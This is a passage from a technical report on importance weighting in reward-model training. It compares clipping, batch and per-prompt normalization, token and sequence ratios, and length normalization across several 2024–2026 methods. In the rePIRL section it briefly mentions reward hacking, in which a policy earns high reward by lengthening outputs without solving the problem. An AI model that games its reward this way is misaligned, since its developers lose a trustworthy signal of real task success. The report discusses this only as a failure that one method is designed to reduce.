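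The three-length example shows how much this can matter. The last column below gives the slope at which the average batch-normalized update is zero when the weights are exact and the batches are random.

| Pairs per batch | Influence of w = 10 | Influence of w = 100 | Influence of w = 10,000 | Fitted slope, three-length example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.78 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | +0.31 |
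| 16 | 6.4 | 14 | 16 | −0.44 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 39 | 64 | −0.74 |
| 256 | 9.7 | 72 | 250 | −0.77 |
| Whole dataset | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | −0.78 |

The reward model favours longer responses with a batch size of 4 but shorter ones with a batch size of 16, although the data and the importance weights are the same. Only a larger batch reduces the bias that causes this. More data or more steps would not help, because the bias is the same at every step.

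A batch of 64 is nearly large enough in this example because the largest weight is 9. It is far too small in the log-normal illustration, where the weights in a typical batch would add up to about 23, compared with an expected value of 64, and the heaviest pair would hold a little under half of the total. Normalizing over the batch would give the 49 pairs with weights above 528 at most 1.1% of the influence, compared with 12% after clipping at 528 and 31% with exact weights. The approximation that the bias shrinks as 1/n applies only when the batch is much larger than the mean squared weight, which is 13,900 in this illustration.

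A large batch rarely fits in the memory of one processor, so training code splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. If the code normalizes the weights within each micro-batch, no weight can exceed the micro-batch size. With micro-batches of one pair, a common setting for long responses, every weight becomes 1 and the reward model is trained unweighted.

Dividing by the average over the dataset avoids these problems and has almost no downside. A developer who then wants a cap can set one explicitly and measure how much of the total weight it removes.

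### Normalizing within a prompt

Clipping, tempering and relative weights all reduce the influence of the prompts on which the policy has moved most. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for its prompt undoes this by giving every prompt the same total weight. It also removes some noise from exact weights, which have an expected value of 1 on each prompt but rarely average exactly 1 over a few samples.

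Normalizing within each prompt requires several pairs per prompt. With only one pair, the normalized weight is always 1, which removes the correction. With k pairs, no normalized weight can exceed k. Collecting rankings instead of single comparisons helps, because four ranked responses yield six pairs. Suppose their ratios are 100, 1, 1 and 1. The three pairs that include the first response have a weight of 100, so each gets 33% of the prompt's total, twice its share under equal weights. The reward model then learns mostly how that response compares with the alternatives, which is sensible because the response is much more likely under the target policy than under the policy that generated the data.

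Giving every prompt the same total weight can also give unrepresentative responses too much influence. On a prompt where the policy has moved far, the labelled pairs usually all have tiny weights, because none of them resembles what the target policy now writes. If the log-weight has a variance of 20, the median weight is e^(−10), or about 0.00005. Normalization scales these pairs up until together they count as much as the pairs from a prompt with representative data, and the most typical pair may get nearly all of that weight. A developer can detect these prompts by the small sum of their weights before normalization.

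### Clipping and normalizing together

The order of clipping and normalizing matters here too. In the batch of four with weights 100, 1, 1 and 1, clipping at 10 and then normalizing gives the heavy pair 10/13, or 77%, of the update. Normalizing first, to an average of 1, reduces its weight to 3.9, so the cap of 10 has no effect. Weights that average 1 can't exceed the number of pairs in the group, so a cap at or above that number never applies.

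*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips first and then normalizes within each prompt. Its method is for policy training and is meant to preserve the relative probabilities of different correct answers while the policy learns a new task. It estimates an average over the current policy's correct responses using responses from a slightly older policy. It clips the importance ratio for each whole response to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, sets the weight of incorrect responses to zero, and divides by the sum of the weights for the prompt. If ε were 0.2, no correct response could have more than 1.5 times the weight of another, so clipping would remove most of the original variation before the division.

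If a prompt has no correct responses, the sum is zero and the method sets all the weights for that prompt to zero. Reward model training needs a similar rule if it drops pairs with weights above a cap before normalizing, because all the pairs for a prompt may have weights above the cap.

The training library verl can cap importance weights and normalize them over the batch for policy gradients. The example configuration in verl's *Rollout Correction* caps weights at 2.0 and leaves batch normalization off. verl also limits log-ratios to between −20 and 20 so that exponentiating them cannot overflow.

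### Softmax weights in a process reward model

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses batch-normalized weights to train a process reward model, which scores every token of a solution to a mathematics or coding problem. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour, in this case four solutions per problem written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No annotator compares responses, and the loss is not Bradley-Terry.

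The method assumes that an expert writes a solution τ with probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), where r(τ) is the sum of the token rewards. Maximizing the likelihood of the expert solutions means raising their rewards and lowering the average reward under the distribution that the reward model implies. Sampling from that distribution is intractable, so Wu and colleagues sample from the policy in training, πθ, and weight each sample by

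w = exp(r(τ)) / πθ(τ).

The numerator is an unnormalized probability, and the constant that would make it sum to 1 over all possible solutions is intractable to compute. Self-normalization cancels this constant, so the division is essential here, although it is optional for a ratio of two known policies.

The code computes the weight as a logarithm,

log w = r(τ) − Σ log πθ(token),

and applies a softmax across the mini-batch, which exponentiates the log-weights and divides by their sum. Solutions can be 3,000 tokens long. If the average log-probability per token were −0.8, 1/πθ(τ) would be e^2400, while ordinary 32-bit numbers overflow at about e^88. A softmax can subtract the largest log-weight from all the others first, so that nothing overflows.

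Only solutions with a wrong final answer get weights. Correct solutions by the policy count as additional expert solutions. The loss is

Σ w_i r̄(τ_i) / Σ w_i − (average of r̄ over the expert and correct solutions),

where r̄ is the average reward per token. Wu and colleagues use the average in place of the sum to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without solving the problem. With a sum, adding tokens could be enough to raise the score. The derivation used the sum, so the final loss no longer follows the likelihood exactly.

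This loss has no pairs and no logistic function. Its weights contain the reward model's own parameters, so they change at every step. The weights concentrate, perhaps too much, on failed solutions with a high reward relative to their probability. A gap of 5 between two log-weights makes one weight about 150 times the other, and for solutions thousands of tokens long the gaps could easily be in the hundreds. One failed solution would then determine almost the whole first term. Wu and colleagues expect the weights to approach 1 as the policy improves, but they do not report an effective sample size. They used a mini-batch size of 32 and did not vary it.

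On five mathematics tests, the full method averaged 33.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.7% for reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the averages were 41.6% and 38.4%. To test the importance correction, Wu and colleagues compared the method with a baseline that makes more policy updates between reward-model updates, which should bring the policy closer to the distribution that the weights correct for. The weighted method did better on all the mathematics tests. They credit the weights for the gain, but changing the number of policy updates also alters the training in other ways. A cleaner test would remove only the weights.

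Wu and colleagues show that the reward loss of PRIME, another method for training process reward models, resembles theirs without the importance weights. On the same tests, PRIME averaged 29.9% with the smaller model and 39.3% with the larger one, 3.6 and 2.3 points below their method. But PRIME also uses no expert solutions and defines its reward differently, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the weights. Differences of this size can also depend on a few problems. Treating the policy's correct solutions as expert data raised the smaller model's average from 31.7% to 33.5%, and most of that gain came from two problems on a 30-problem test.

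## Per-token, per-sequence and length-normalized weights

The exact weight of a response is the product of its per-token ratios. Training code often caps each ratio before multiplying, averages the ratios, takes their geometric mean, or applies each ratio only to its own token instead. Most of these variants come from policy-gradient training, where the loss is a sum over tokens. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives a complete response one score, so its loss does not split into tokens. In this loss, most of the variants correct for something other than the change of policy.

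### What each combination estimates

Write ρ_t for the probability of token t under the target policy divided by its probability under the data policy, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Multiplying the data policy's probability for a response by ρ_t cancels the old factor for token t and puts the target policy's factor in its place. The other tokens keep their old factors. A loss weighted by ρ_t alone therefore averages over hybrid responses, in which the target policy writes token t and the data policy writes the rest. The same cancellation explains the other combinations, for responses of a fixed length T:

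| Weight | Responses that the weighted loss averages over |
|---|---|
| Product of all T ratios | The target policy writes every token |
| Product up to token t (prefix ratio) | The target policy writes the first t tokens and the data policy finishes |
| Product after token t (suffix ratio) | The data policy writes the first t tokens and the target policy finishes |
| One ratio, ρ_t | The target policy writes only token t |
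| Average of the T ratios | The target policy writes one token, at a random position |
| Geometric mean of the T ratios | A compromise between the two policies that depends on T |

The pair weight multiplies the ratios of all tokens in both responses, because only the full product reweights the data to match the responses that a retrained reward model will have to score. The average of the ratios is much more stable, but it corrects too little. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPO* that when the token ratios ρ_t are close to 1, their product is approximately 1 + Σ(ρ_t − 1). The average over T tokens is 1 + Σ(ρ_t − 1)/T, so its correction for a 53-token response is 53 times too weak, even when the policy has changed only slightly.

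### Capping each token's ratio before multiplying

Capping each token's ratio prevents a single very large ratio from inflating the product. But every capped factor averages slightly less than 1 under the data policy, and these shortfalls compound. In the log-normal illustration, where per-token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, a cap of 2 lowers the average factor to 0.9985. Pairs of 53-token responses then keep 0.9985^106, or about 85%, of their total weight. A cap of 1.5 lowers the average factor to 0.985, and the pairs keep 20%.

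The loss grows with length, yet the cap hardly limits the weight, since 106 factors capped at 1.5 each can still multiply to more than 10^18. Tangri and Calliess cap the running product, so that large and small ratios can cancel before the cap applies.

Unequal upper and lower limits cause a different problem by shifting the average log-ratio. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, propose PEAR, which reweights supervised fine-tuning so that the model does better in later reinforcement learning. PEAR limits each token's log-ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3 before adding them up, so a token can raise the log-weight almost four times as much as it can lower it. For the log-ratios in the illustration, these limits change the average from −0.045 per token to about +0.04, so the typical log-weight of a 200-token response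 would go from −9 to about +8.

PEAR also limits the final log-weight to between −10 and 5, which stops this growth, but 17 tokens at the per-token upper limit are enough to reach 5. The log-ratios in PEAR's experiments may be smaller than these. A developer who used the same limits for a reward model could still give long responses large weights merely because they are long.

### Length normalization is tempering with exponent 1/T

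The length-normalized weight of a response is the geometric mean of its ratios:

(ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T)^(1/T) = w^(1/T) = exp(average log-ratio).

Length normalization is tempering with an exponent of 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the response. The exponent is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.005 for 200. If tempering is interpreted as a change to the KL penalty, this exponent multiplies the penalty by T, so the reward model is trained on long responses as if they came from a policy with a much larger KL penalty.

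If a 20-token response and a 200-token response both have an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token, their log-weights are 2 and 20, so their exact weights are about 7.4 and 4.9 × 10^8. Their length-normalized weights are both e^0.1, or about 1.105.

Shen and colleagues prove the general statement. If log w_1 / T_1 = log w_2 / T_2 = m, both normalized weights equal e^m, but the exact weights are e^(T_1 m) and e^(T_2 m), which differ by a factor of e^((T_2 − T_1)m), about 66 million in the example. They add that the distribution implied by the normalized weights approaches the data policy as T grows, so the longest responses get the least correction. *ReSPO* (2026) raises the same objection and applies one fixed function of the full weight at every length.

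Exact weights average 1 under the data policy, so at most about one response in 490 million can have a weight as large as 4.9 × 10^8. A developer who finds one in a preference dataset should suspect a mistake in the probabilities. Normalization more often hides a very small weight than a very large one. A typical response in the illustration has an average log-ratio of −0.045, so its exact weight is 0.41 at 20 tokens and 0.00012 at 200, but its normalized weight is 0.956 at both lengths.

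Length normalization removes almost all of the correction. At 53 tokens, the exact weight is about 0.09 for a typical response from the data policy and about 11 for a typical response from the target policy. After normalization, these weights become 0.956 and 1.046. The effective sample size is then 99.8% of the number of responses because the loss is almost unweighted.

### The case for normalizing

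Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the length-normalized method GSPO in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, and Alibaba used it to train its Qwen3 models. GSPO was meant to replace GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt and weights each token by its own ratio. They argue that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. They use the exponent 1/T because, without it, changes in the likelihood of a few tokens can make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

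The second reason also applies to reward models. The table shows how much of the total weight of single responses from the illustration remains after clipping under three rules. Each rule sets the cap at 10 for 20 tokens.

| How the cap grows with length | Cap at 200 tokens | Weight kept, 20 tokens | Weight kept, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10 | 94% | 10% |
| Its logarithm grows as √T | about 1,450 | 94% | 43% |
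| Its logarithm grows as T | 10 billion | 94% | over 99.9% |

A fixed cap on the exact weight barely affects short responses but removes most of the weight of long ones, so the clipped loss shifts towards short responses. A fixed cap on the normalized weight corresponds to the last row, because w^(1/T) ≤ c means w ≤ c^T. This cap treats lengths evenly but allows exact weights of up to 10 billion, so it would not control the noise if the loss used exact weights.

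*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the √T rule for policy gradients because the standard deviation of a sum of independent log-ratios grows as √T. In the illustration, the rule still cuts long responses more because the target policy's average log-weight grows in proportion to T.

The best rule depends on the cap's purpose. A fixed cap limits any one pair's influence equally well at every length, and the bound on the noise from clipped weights does not depend on length. A fixed cap fails only if the developer also wants to keep the target policy's mix of lengths.

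With its own settings, GSPO gives nearly equal weight to all responses inside its clipping range and filters out some of those that have drifted too far. The range runs from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO, so any response inside it has a normalized weight within 0.04% of 1. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit corresponds to an exact weight of about 1.5.

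In training runs with a 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did and still learned more efficiently. This result supports filtering whole responses in policy training, but it provides little evidence about whether a normalized weight can correct a reward model.

### Pairs of unequal length

To normalize the weight of a preference pair, a developer can take the geometric mean of the token ratios in each response and multiply the two results, or take one geometric mean over the tokens of both responses. A third option is to raise the weight to a fixed exponent. The table compares the three options, with average log-ratios in brackets.

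| Pair | Exact weight | Each response normalized | Normalized over the pair | Fixed exponent 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens (+0.1) and 200 tokens (−0.05) | 0.0003 | 1.051 | 0.964 | 0.923 |
| 20 tokens (−0.1) and 200 tokens (+0.05) | 2,981 | 0.951 | 1.037 | 1.083 |
| 110 tokens (+0.1) and 110 tokens (−0.05) | 245 | 1.051 | 1.025 | 1.057 |

Normalizing each response separately makes a token in the 20-token response count ten times as much as a token in the 200-token response. In the first two rows, this reverses the correction by giving the larger weight to the pair that the target policy would almost never produce. Taking one geometric mean over the pair keeps each weight on the correct side of 1 but can misorder pairs with different total lengths. The fixed exponent always preserves the order of the exact weights.

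None of the three weights depends on which response won, so a correctly specified reward model would still converge to the true reward with any of them. The choice of weight also matters less when the two responses have similar lengths, as they typically do in the human-labelled summarization data.

### Could normalized weights favour long answers?

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores than they deserve. Exact importance weights can reduce this error if it comes from the data policy's mix of lengths. Among responses of length T to a given prompt, the exact weights average

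(probability that the target policy writes T tokens) / (probability that the data policy writes T tokens).

If reinforcement learning has doubled the share of 200-token responses, their exact weights average 2. Length normalization raises each weight to the power 1/T, which is a concave function, so their normalized weights average at most 2^(1/200), or 1.0035. This removes nearly all of the correction for the change in length.

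In the three-length example, suppose the short, medium and long responses have 50, 100 and 150 tokens. Exact weights gave a slope of −0.78 and no weights gave +0.78. Length-normalized weights give +0.76, so the reward model still gives higher rewards to longer responses. If the policy then learns to write even longer responses, the next round of normalized weights will not correct the error either.

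Normalization preserves whatever length preference the unweighted reward model has, rather than creating the preference for long answers in this example. A dataset that favoured short answers would produce the opposite error.

A developer can correct for length separately. The ratio above requires only the frequency of each length under the two policies, which the developer can estimate from unlabelled samples. Rescaling the weights so that each band of lengths has the right average would restore the balance, but would add some noise in bands with few pairs.

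The studies of length-normalized weights discussed here trained policies and did not measure this effect on a reward model's scores. The closest evidence is the length of the policies' outputs. Shen and colleagues report that, in one run, GSPO's responses grew to over 3,000 tokens before training collapsed. They attribute such failures to long responses dominating the updates. This may not apply to a reward model, which does not generate the responses it trains on.

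### Weighting the steps of a process reward model

The loss of a process reward model is a sum with one term per step. Token-level quantities are appropriate here, but the right ratio depends on what the labels mean.

If annotators judge whether each step is correct given the steps before it, the loss at a step ending at token t depends only on the first t tokens, so the prefix ratio is its exact importance weight. Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policy gradients. Given the first t tokens, the product of the remaining tokens' ratios averages 1, so including them adds noise without removing any bias.

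The saving can be large. If every token has the same chi-squared divergence δ and the ratios are independent, the variance of the full ratio exceeds that of the prefix ratio by a factor of

((1 + δ)^T − 1) / ((1 + δ)^t − 1).

With the illustration's log-ratios, δ is about 0.094. For a step that ends at token 50 of a 200-token solution, the factor is about 740,000.

Many process reward models instead copy the label of the final answer onto every step. The score then predicts whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. That depends on the policy that finishes it, so the exact weight is again the full ratio. With only the prefix ratio, the reward model learns how often the data policy succeeds when it continues the target policy's partial solutions. If the data policy succeeds from some point 30% of the time and the target policy 60%, the learned score is −0.85 where it should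 be +0.41. This error remains even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, because the labels come from the data policy's completions.

The policy-gradient method of Zhang, Ye and colleagues has the same problem. Their proof assumes that the advantage (a measure of how much better a token is than the alternatives) depends only on the text so far, but in their experiments they give every token the advantage computed from the final reward, which also depends on the rest of the response.

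### Results from policy training

Shen and colleagues compared token ratios, normalized ratios and whole-response ratios on mathematics problems. Their method, VESPO, replaces the whole-response weight w by

w^(c1) × exp(c2(1 − w)),

with no division by length. The table gives average accuracy on four tests for a 30-billion-parameter model. Staleness is the number of successive updates made from one batch of responses.

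| Staleness | GRPO (token ratios) | GSPO (normalized) | VESPO (whole response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 61.8% |

The gaps were smaller with other models. At a staleness of 8, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 28.3% with VESPO and 26.7% with GSPO. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 60.9% with both VESPO and SAPO, a method that reshapes each token's ratio smoothly. The methods also differ in how they suppress extreme ratios, so the table does not isolate the effect of length normalization.

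A separate test changed only the normalization. VESPO trained stably on the full log-weight, but dividing the log-weight by √T caused periodic gradient spikes, and dividing it by T led to collapse around step 350. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of long responses. The normalized version may instead have collapsed because normalized weights are always close to 1, where VESPO's formula hardly suppresses anything, including stale responses.

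VESPO's formula would work poorly in a reward model's loss. For responses with above-average rewards, c1 is 2 and c2 is 3, so a response that the current policy makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.2, and one that it makes ten times as likely gets almost zero. This restrains a policy that has already moved far in one direction, but in a reward model's loss it would discard the pairs most typical of the target policy. In the three-length example, it gives a slope of about +1, as dropping those pairs does.

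### Token and sequence options in verl

The training library verl can apply its cap to token weights or to sequence weights. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, lists typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for token weights and 2 to 10 for sequence weights. The bias of token weights can grow with the square of the response length, so Li recommends them only when the two policies are close. verl can also reject responses whose geometric mean falls outside a range such as 0.999 to 1.001, but it does not use the mean as a weight.

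Li's reason for the filter is a problem the documentation calls the "Length Trap". If each token's ratio is about 1.1, a 10-token response has a weight of 2.6 and a 100-token response has a weight of about 13,780. A rule that rejects large weights then keeps short answers and discards long chains of reasoning.

In the log-normal illustration, most rejections happen instead because the weight is too small. A rule that keeps weights between 0.5 and 2 accepts 49% of 10-token responses but only 6% of 100-token ones, and 90% of the 100-token responses fall below the lower limit. The geometric filter treats the two lengths almost equally, but with a range of 0.999 to 1.001 it would reject over 99% of both. Such a narrow range is suitable for small numerical differences between two copies of the same model, but useless for a policy that has had long reinforcement learning.

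Reward model retraining usually involves much larger shifts than policy-gradient updates do. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 samples of policy training. Caps and ranges tuned for policy gradients therefore transfer poorly to reward model losses, even though the ratio formulas are the same. Policy-gradient weights can also help by slowing changes to the policy, as in weighted DPO, which a reward model's fixed weights don't do.

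### Fine-tuning with suffix ratios

PEAR is closer to reward model training because it weights a fixed dataset of responses from another model. Its simplest version gives every token the weight of the whole response. The default version weights the loss at token t by the ratios of the tokens after t, with a small discount for distance. A third version gives all the tokens in a block the same weight.

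On unfiltered solutions, the suffix ratio averages to 1 given the first t tokens, so it should leave the average loss unchanged. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, however, kept only solutions with correct final answers. With this filter, and without the discount and the clipping, the suffix ratio weights each partial solution in proportion to the probability that the target policy would finish it correctly. PEAR therefore emphasizes beginnings that the target policy can complete correctly.

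The table gives average accuracy on mathematics tests after fine-tuning and then identical reinforcement learning, for four sizes of the Qwen3 model:

| Weights in fine-tuning | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| Each token's own ratio | 10% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
| Suffix ratio (PEAR) | 12% | 26% | 44% | 41% |

Weighting each token by its own ratio was worse than no weighting for three of the four models. All three versions of PEAR beat ordinary fine-tuning on logic puzzles, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues describe the whole-response version as highly effective despite its simplicity. These results give some support to weights that take account of more than one token, though the experiments measured a policy's accuracy on tasks with answers that a program could check.

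PEAR's results on logic puzzles are relevant to preference data of unknown origin. PEAR still clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning when probabilities from a different Qwen3 model replaced those of the data policy, and the best substitute matched the true data policy in single-attempt accuracy. However, PEAR's tight clipping may make it unusually tolerant of errors in the ratios, and all the substitutes came from the same model family as the true data policy. A reward model trained with exact weights could be much more sensitive to such errors.

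### An early length-normalized weight

Length normalization appeared in preference training before GSPO. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, derived Weighted Preference Optimization by imagining that the current policy generates new pairs and that the trainer keeps only those already in the labelled dataset. The surviving pairs would occur in proportion to πi(a_w) πi(a_l). These products are tiny and vary enormously, so Zhou and colleagues replaced each probability by its geometric mean per token:

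u(a) = exp( (1/T) Σ log πi(token) ).

The weight of a pair is u(a_w) u(a_l). It is a normalized probability rather than a normalized ratio, so a response can get a low weight just because its prompt allows many different answers. To reduce this effect, the default version divides each token's probability by Σ πi(v)², summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point. A simpler version divides by the probability of the most likely token.

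The experiments used DPO on about 63,000 pairs written by other models. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the automatic judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no weights | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Plain geometric mean | 22.0% | 20.3% |
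| Divided by the most likely token | 23.0% | 21.4% |
| Divided by the average sampled token | 24.4% | 23.7% |

The default version's length-controlled win rate had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs, as large as the gain from the plain geometric mean. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how predictable each token was. The default version raised the raw win rate by 5.1 points and the length-controlled rate by 3.8, which would be consistent with somewhat longer answers. This difference is within the noise, and it can't be attributed to the exponent without a version that skips length normalization.

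Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting only one response of each pair. Weighting only the rejected response worked about as well as weighting both, while weighting only the preferred response did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. These results fit the bias that one-sided weights cause in a reward model, but Zhou and colleagues explain them differently. They say that training pushes the policy away from rejected responses, which helps most when the policy would produce those responses itself.

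## What weights do during the training of a large network

The earlier sections were mostly about where the minimum of a weighted loss lies. Training a large network usually stops before reaching that minimum or, when the network can fit every label, has no finite minimum to reach. In both cases, the effect of a weight also depends on the optimizer and how long training runs.

### A weight is a step size

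Take one pair with weight w and margin Δ = r(s, a_w) − r(s, a_l). The gradient of its weighted Bradley-Terry loss is

−w × (1 − σ(Δ)) × ∇Δ,

so gradient descent with learning rate γ changes the parameters by

γw × (1 − σ(Δ)) × ∇Δ.

The weight multiplies the learning rate for this pair. The middle factor is the prediction error, which is near 1 if the model scores the wrong response far above the right one and near 0 if it does the reverse. A pair with weight 100 and a margin of 5 has an error of 0.0067, so the product of its weight and error is 0.67. For a pair with weight 1 and equal scores, the product is 0.5. The heavy pair therefore has little more influence than the light one once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

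The last factor, ∇Δ, also varies between pairs. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) relates its size to the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. If the representations are similar, the gradients for the two responses nearly cancel. In the final layer, a pair with weight 10 gets an update of the same size as an equally misjudged pair with weight 1 whose representations are ten times further apart.

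A large weight can also make a single step too long. An example with weight 100 should count as 100 copies of itself, but multiplying its gradient by 100 is not equivalent to making 100 separate updates, as Karampatziakis and Langford (2010) point out in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*. The error shrinks after each separate update, whereas the multiplied step uses only the initial error. Suppose a unit-weight step from a margin of 0 raises the margin by 0.05. One step with weight 100 raises it to 5, while 100 small steps raise it to about 2.2. With weight 1,000, the margins are 50 and about 4.6.

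Karampatziakis and Langford derived a formula for the combined effect of many tiny updates. Using the formula improved predictions in their text classification experiments and made the choice of learning rate less critical. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) later proved that such updates have a better worst-case guarantee than ordinary gradient descent. Both results are for linear models, where every update on an example points in the same direction, so the formula does not apply directly to a large network.

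### Why weights can fade

With noise-free labels, a margin that the network can adjust independently grows roughly as log(wt), where t is the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate, with ∇Δ scaled to length 1). The table compares two pairs with such margins, both starting at 0.

| Training time t | Margin at weight 1 | Margin at weight 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.44 | 89 |
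| 1 | 0.44 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18.4 | 1.3 |

Both margins keep growing while the gap between them stays the same, so the weight's effect shrinks relative to the spread of the scores. When the pairs share a network's parameters, the same process eventually makes the rankings independent of the weights.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. They trained for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), with nine random initializations for each setting. Early in training, heavier weights on dogs made the network label more test images as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relationship to the share of images labeled as dogs.

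Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the effect of the importance weights, because the network could still fit all the labels. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton objected to relying on the L2 penalty because the size of the correction would then depend on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the importance weights.

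They found that removing training examples from one class did have a lasting effect, and suggested subsampling as an alternative to weighting. For a reward model, a developer could keep each pair with probability min(w, 10)/10 and train without weights. In the log-normal illustration, this would leave about 8,900 of the 278,496 pairs, while clipping at 10 gives an effective number of 16,000.

### The theory that followed

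Byrd and Lipton drew on a proof by Soudry and colleagues. If some linear classifier gets every training label right, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the one with the largest minimum margin. Copying or weighting an example does not change this classifier.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* proved that when a linear classifier can fit all the labels, weighted training converges to the same direction as unweighted training. The bound on the remaining distance after t steps shrinks as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. When no linear classifier fits all the labels, the weights determine a unique finite solution on the part of the data that cannot be separated, and their effect is permanent.

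*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result to weights that change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the parameters can only move within the space that those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits every label. Positive weights affect the path the parameters take, but training still ends at this point.

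Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared loss, and showed that a small L2 penalty does not help. If the training loss falls below ε, the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions differ by an amount of order √ε. The weights can therefore have much lasting effect only if the penalty visibly worsens the fit to the training data. The theorems assume training without early stopping. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early helps on some easy tasks, but they cite studies in which reweighting still brought no significant gain in real applications.

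### Losses with heavier tails

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) attributed the fading effect of weights to the logistic loss, which falls exponentially at large margins, so that a small increase in margin can cancel a large weight. They replaced this exponential tail with a power of the margin, such as 1/Δ. In the example with independent pairs, margins then grow as the cube root of wt, so a pair with weight 100 keeps a margin about 4.6 times as large as that of a pair with weight 1, however long training lasts.

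In tests on two image datasets, with networks trained until they fitted every label, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2, the opposite of tempering, helped further. When training stopped early, weights helped with both losses, but the new loss had a clear advantage on only one dataset.

A heavier tail would distort the rewards that a reward model learns, because the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true reward only if it is the negative log-likelihood of the labels. With the version that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, a response that 90% of annotators prefer would get a margin of 1.8 instead of the correct 2.2, and one that 99% prefer would get 5.6 instead of 4.6. These margins are also inconsistent with one another. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the two margins add up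 to 3.6, but the best margin for A against C under the new loss is 5.1. The loss alone would therefore make a reward model misspecified, even if the model could represent the true reward exactly.

### Early training and retraining the last layer

Recent work has examined when in training, and in which settings, weights still matter. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare digits only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at similar speeds and had improved evenly on them by step 70.

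In the simplified model used to explain this, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a number that measures how strongly the labels express it. This number is about √R times as large for common classes as for rare ones, where R is the ratio of class sizes. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency equalize the learning speeds without changing the final solution. In this report's terms, these are class weights tempered with an exponent of 0.5, so tempering can help balance learning speeds as well as reduce noise.

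Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining only the last layer of a network, where the labels often cannot all be fitted and weights keep their effect. Their goal was to equalize the error rates of two classes. For squared loss and a simple Gaussian model, they derived the weight ratio

π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ/(2π₊ − δ),

where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and common classes and δ is the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples. With a rare class of 20% and δ = 0.2, the best ratio is 7, while the usual inverse-frequency ratio is 4. If δ exceeds 2π₊, no finite weight equalizes the errors.

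A developer could likewise retrain only the last layer of a reward model. With 4,096 inputs and 278,496 pairs, δ is about 0.015, so this formula would barely change the usual ratio. The developer would need pairs that the rest of the network has not already learned to fit, or the last layer alone might separate them.

### Do reward models train for long enough?

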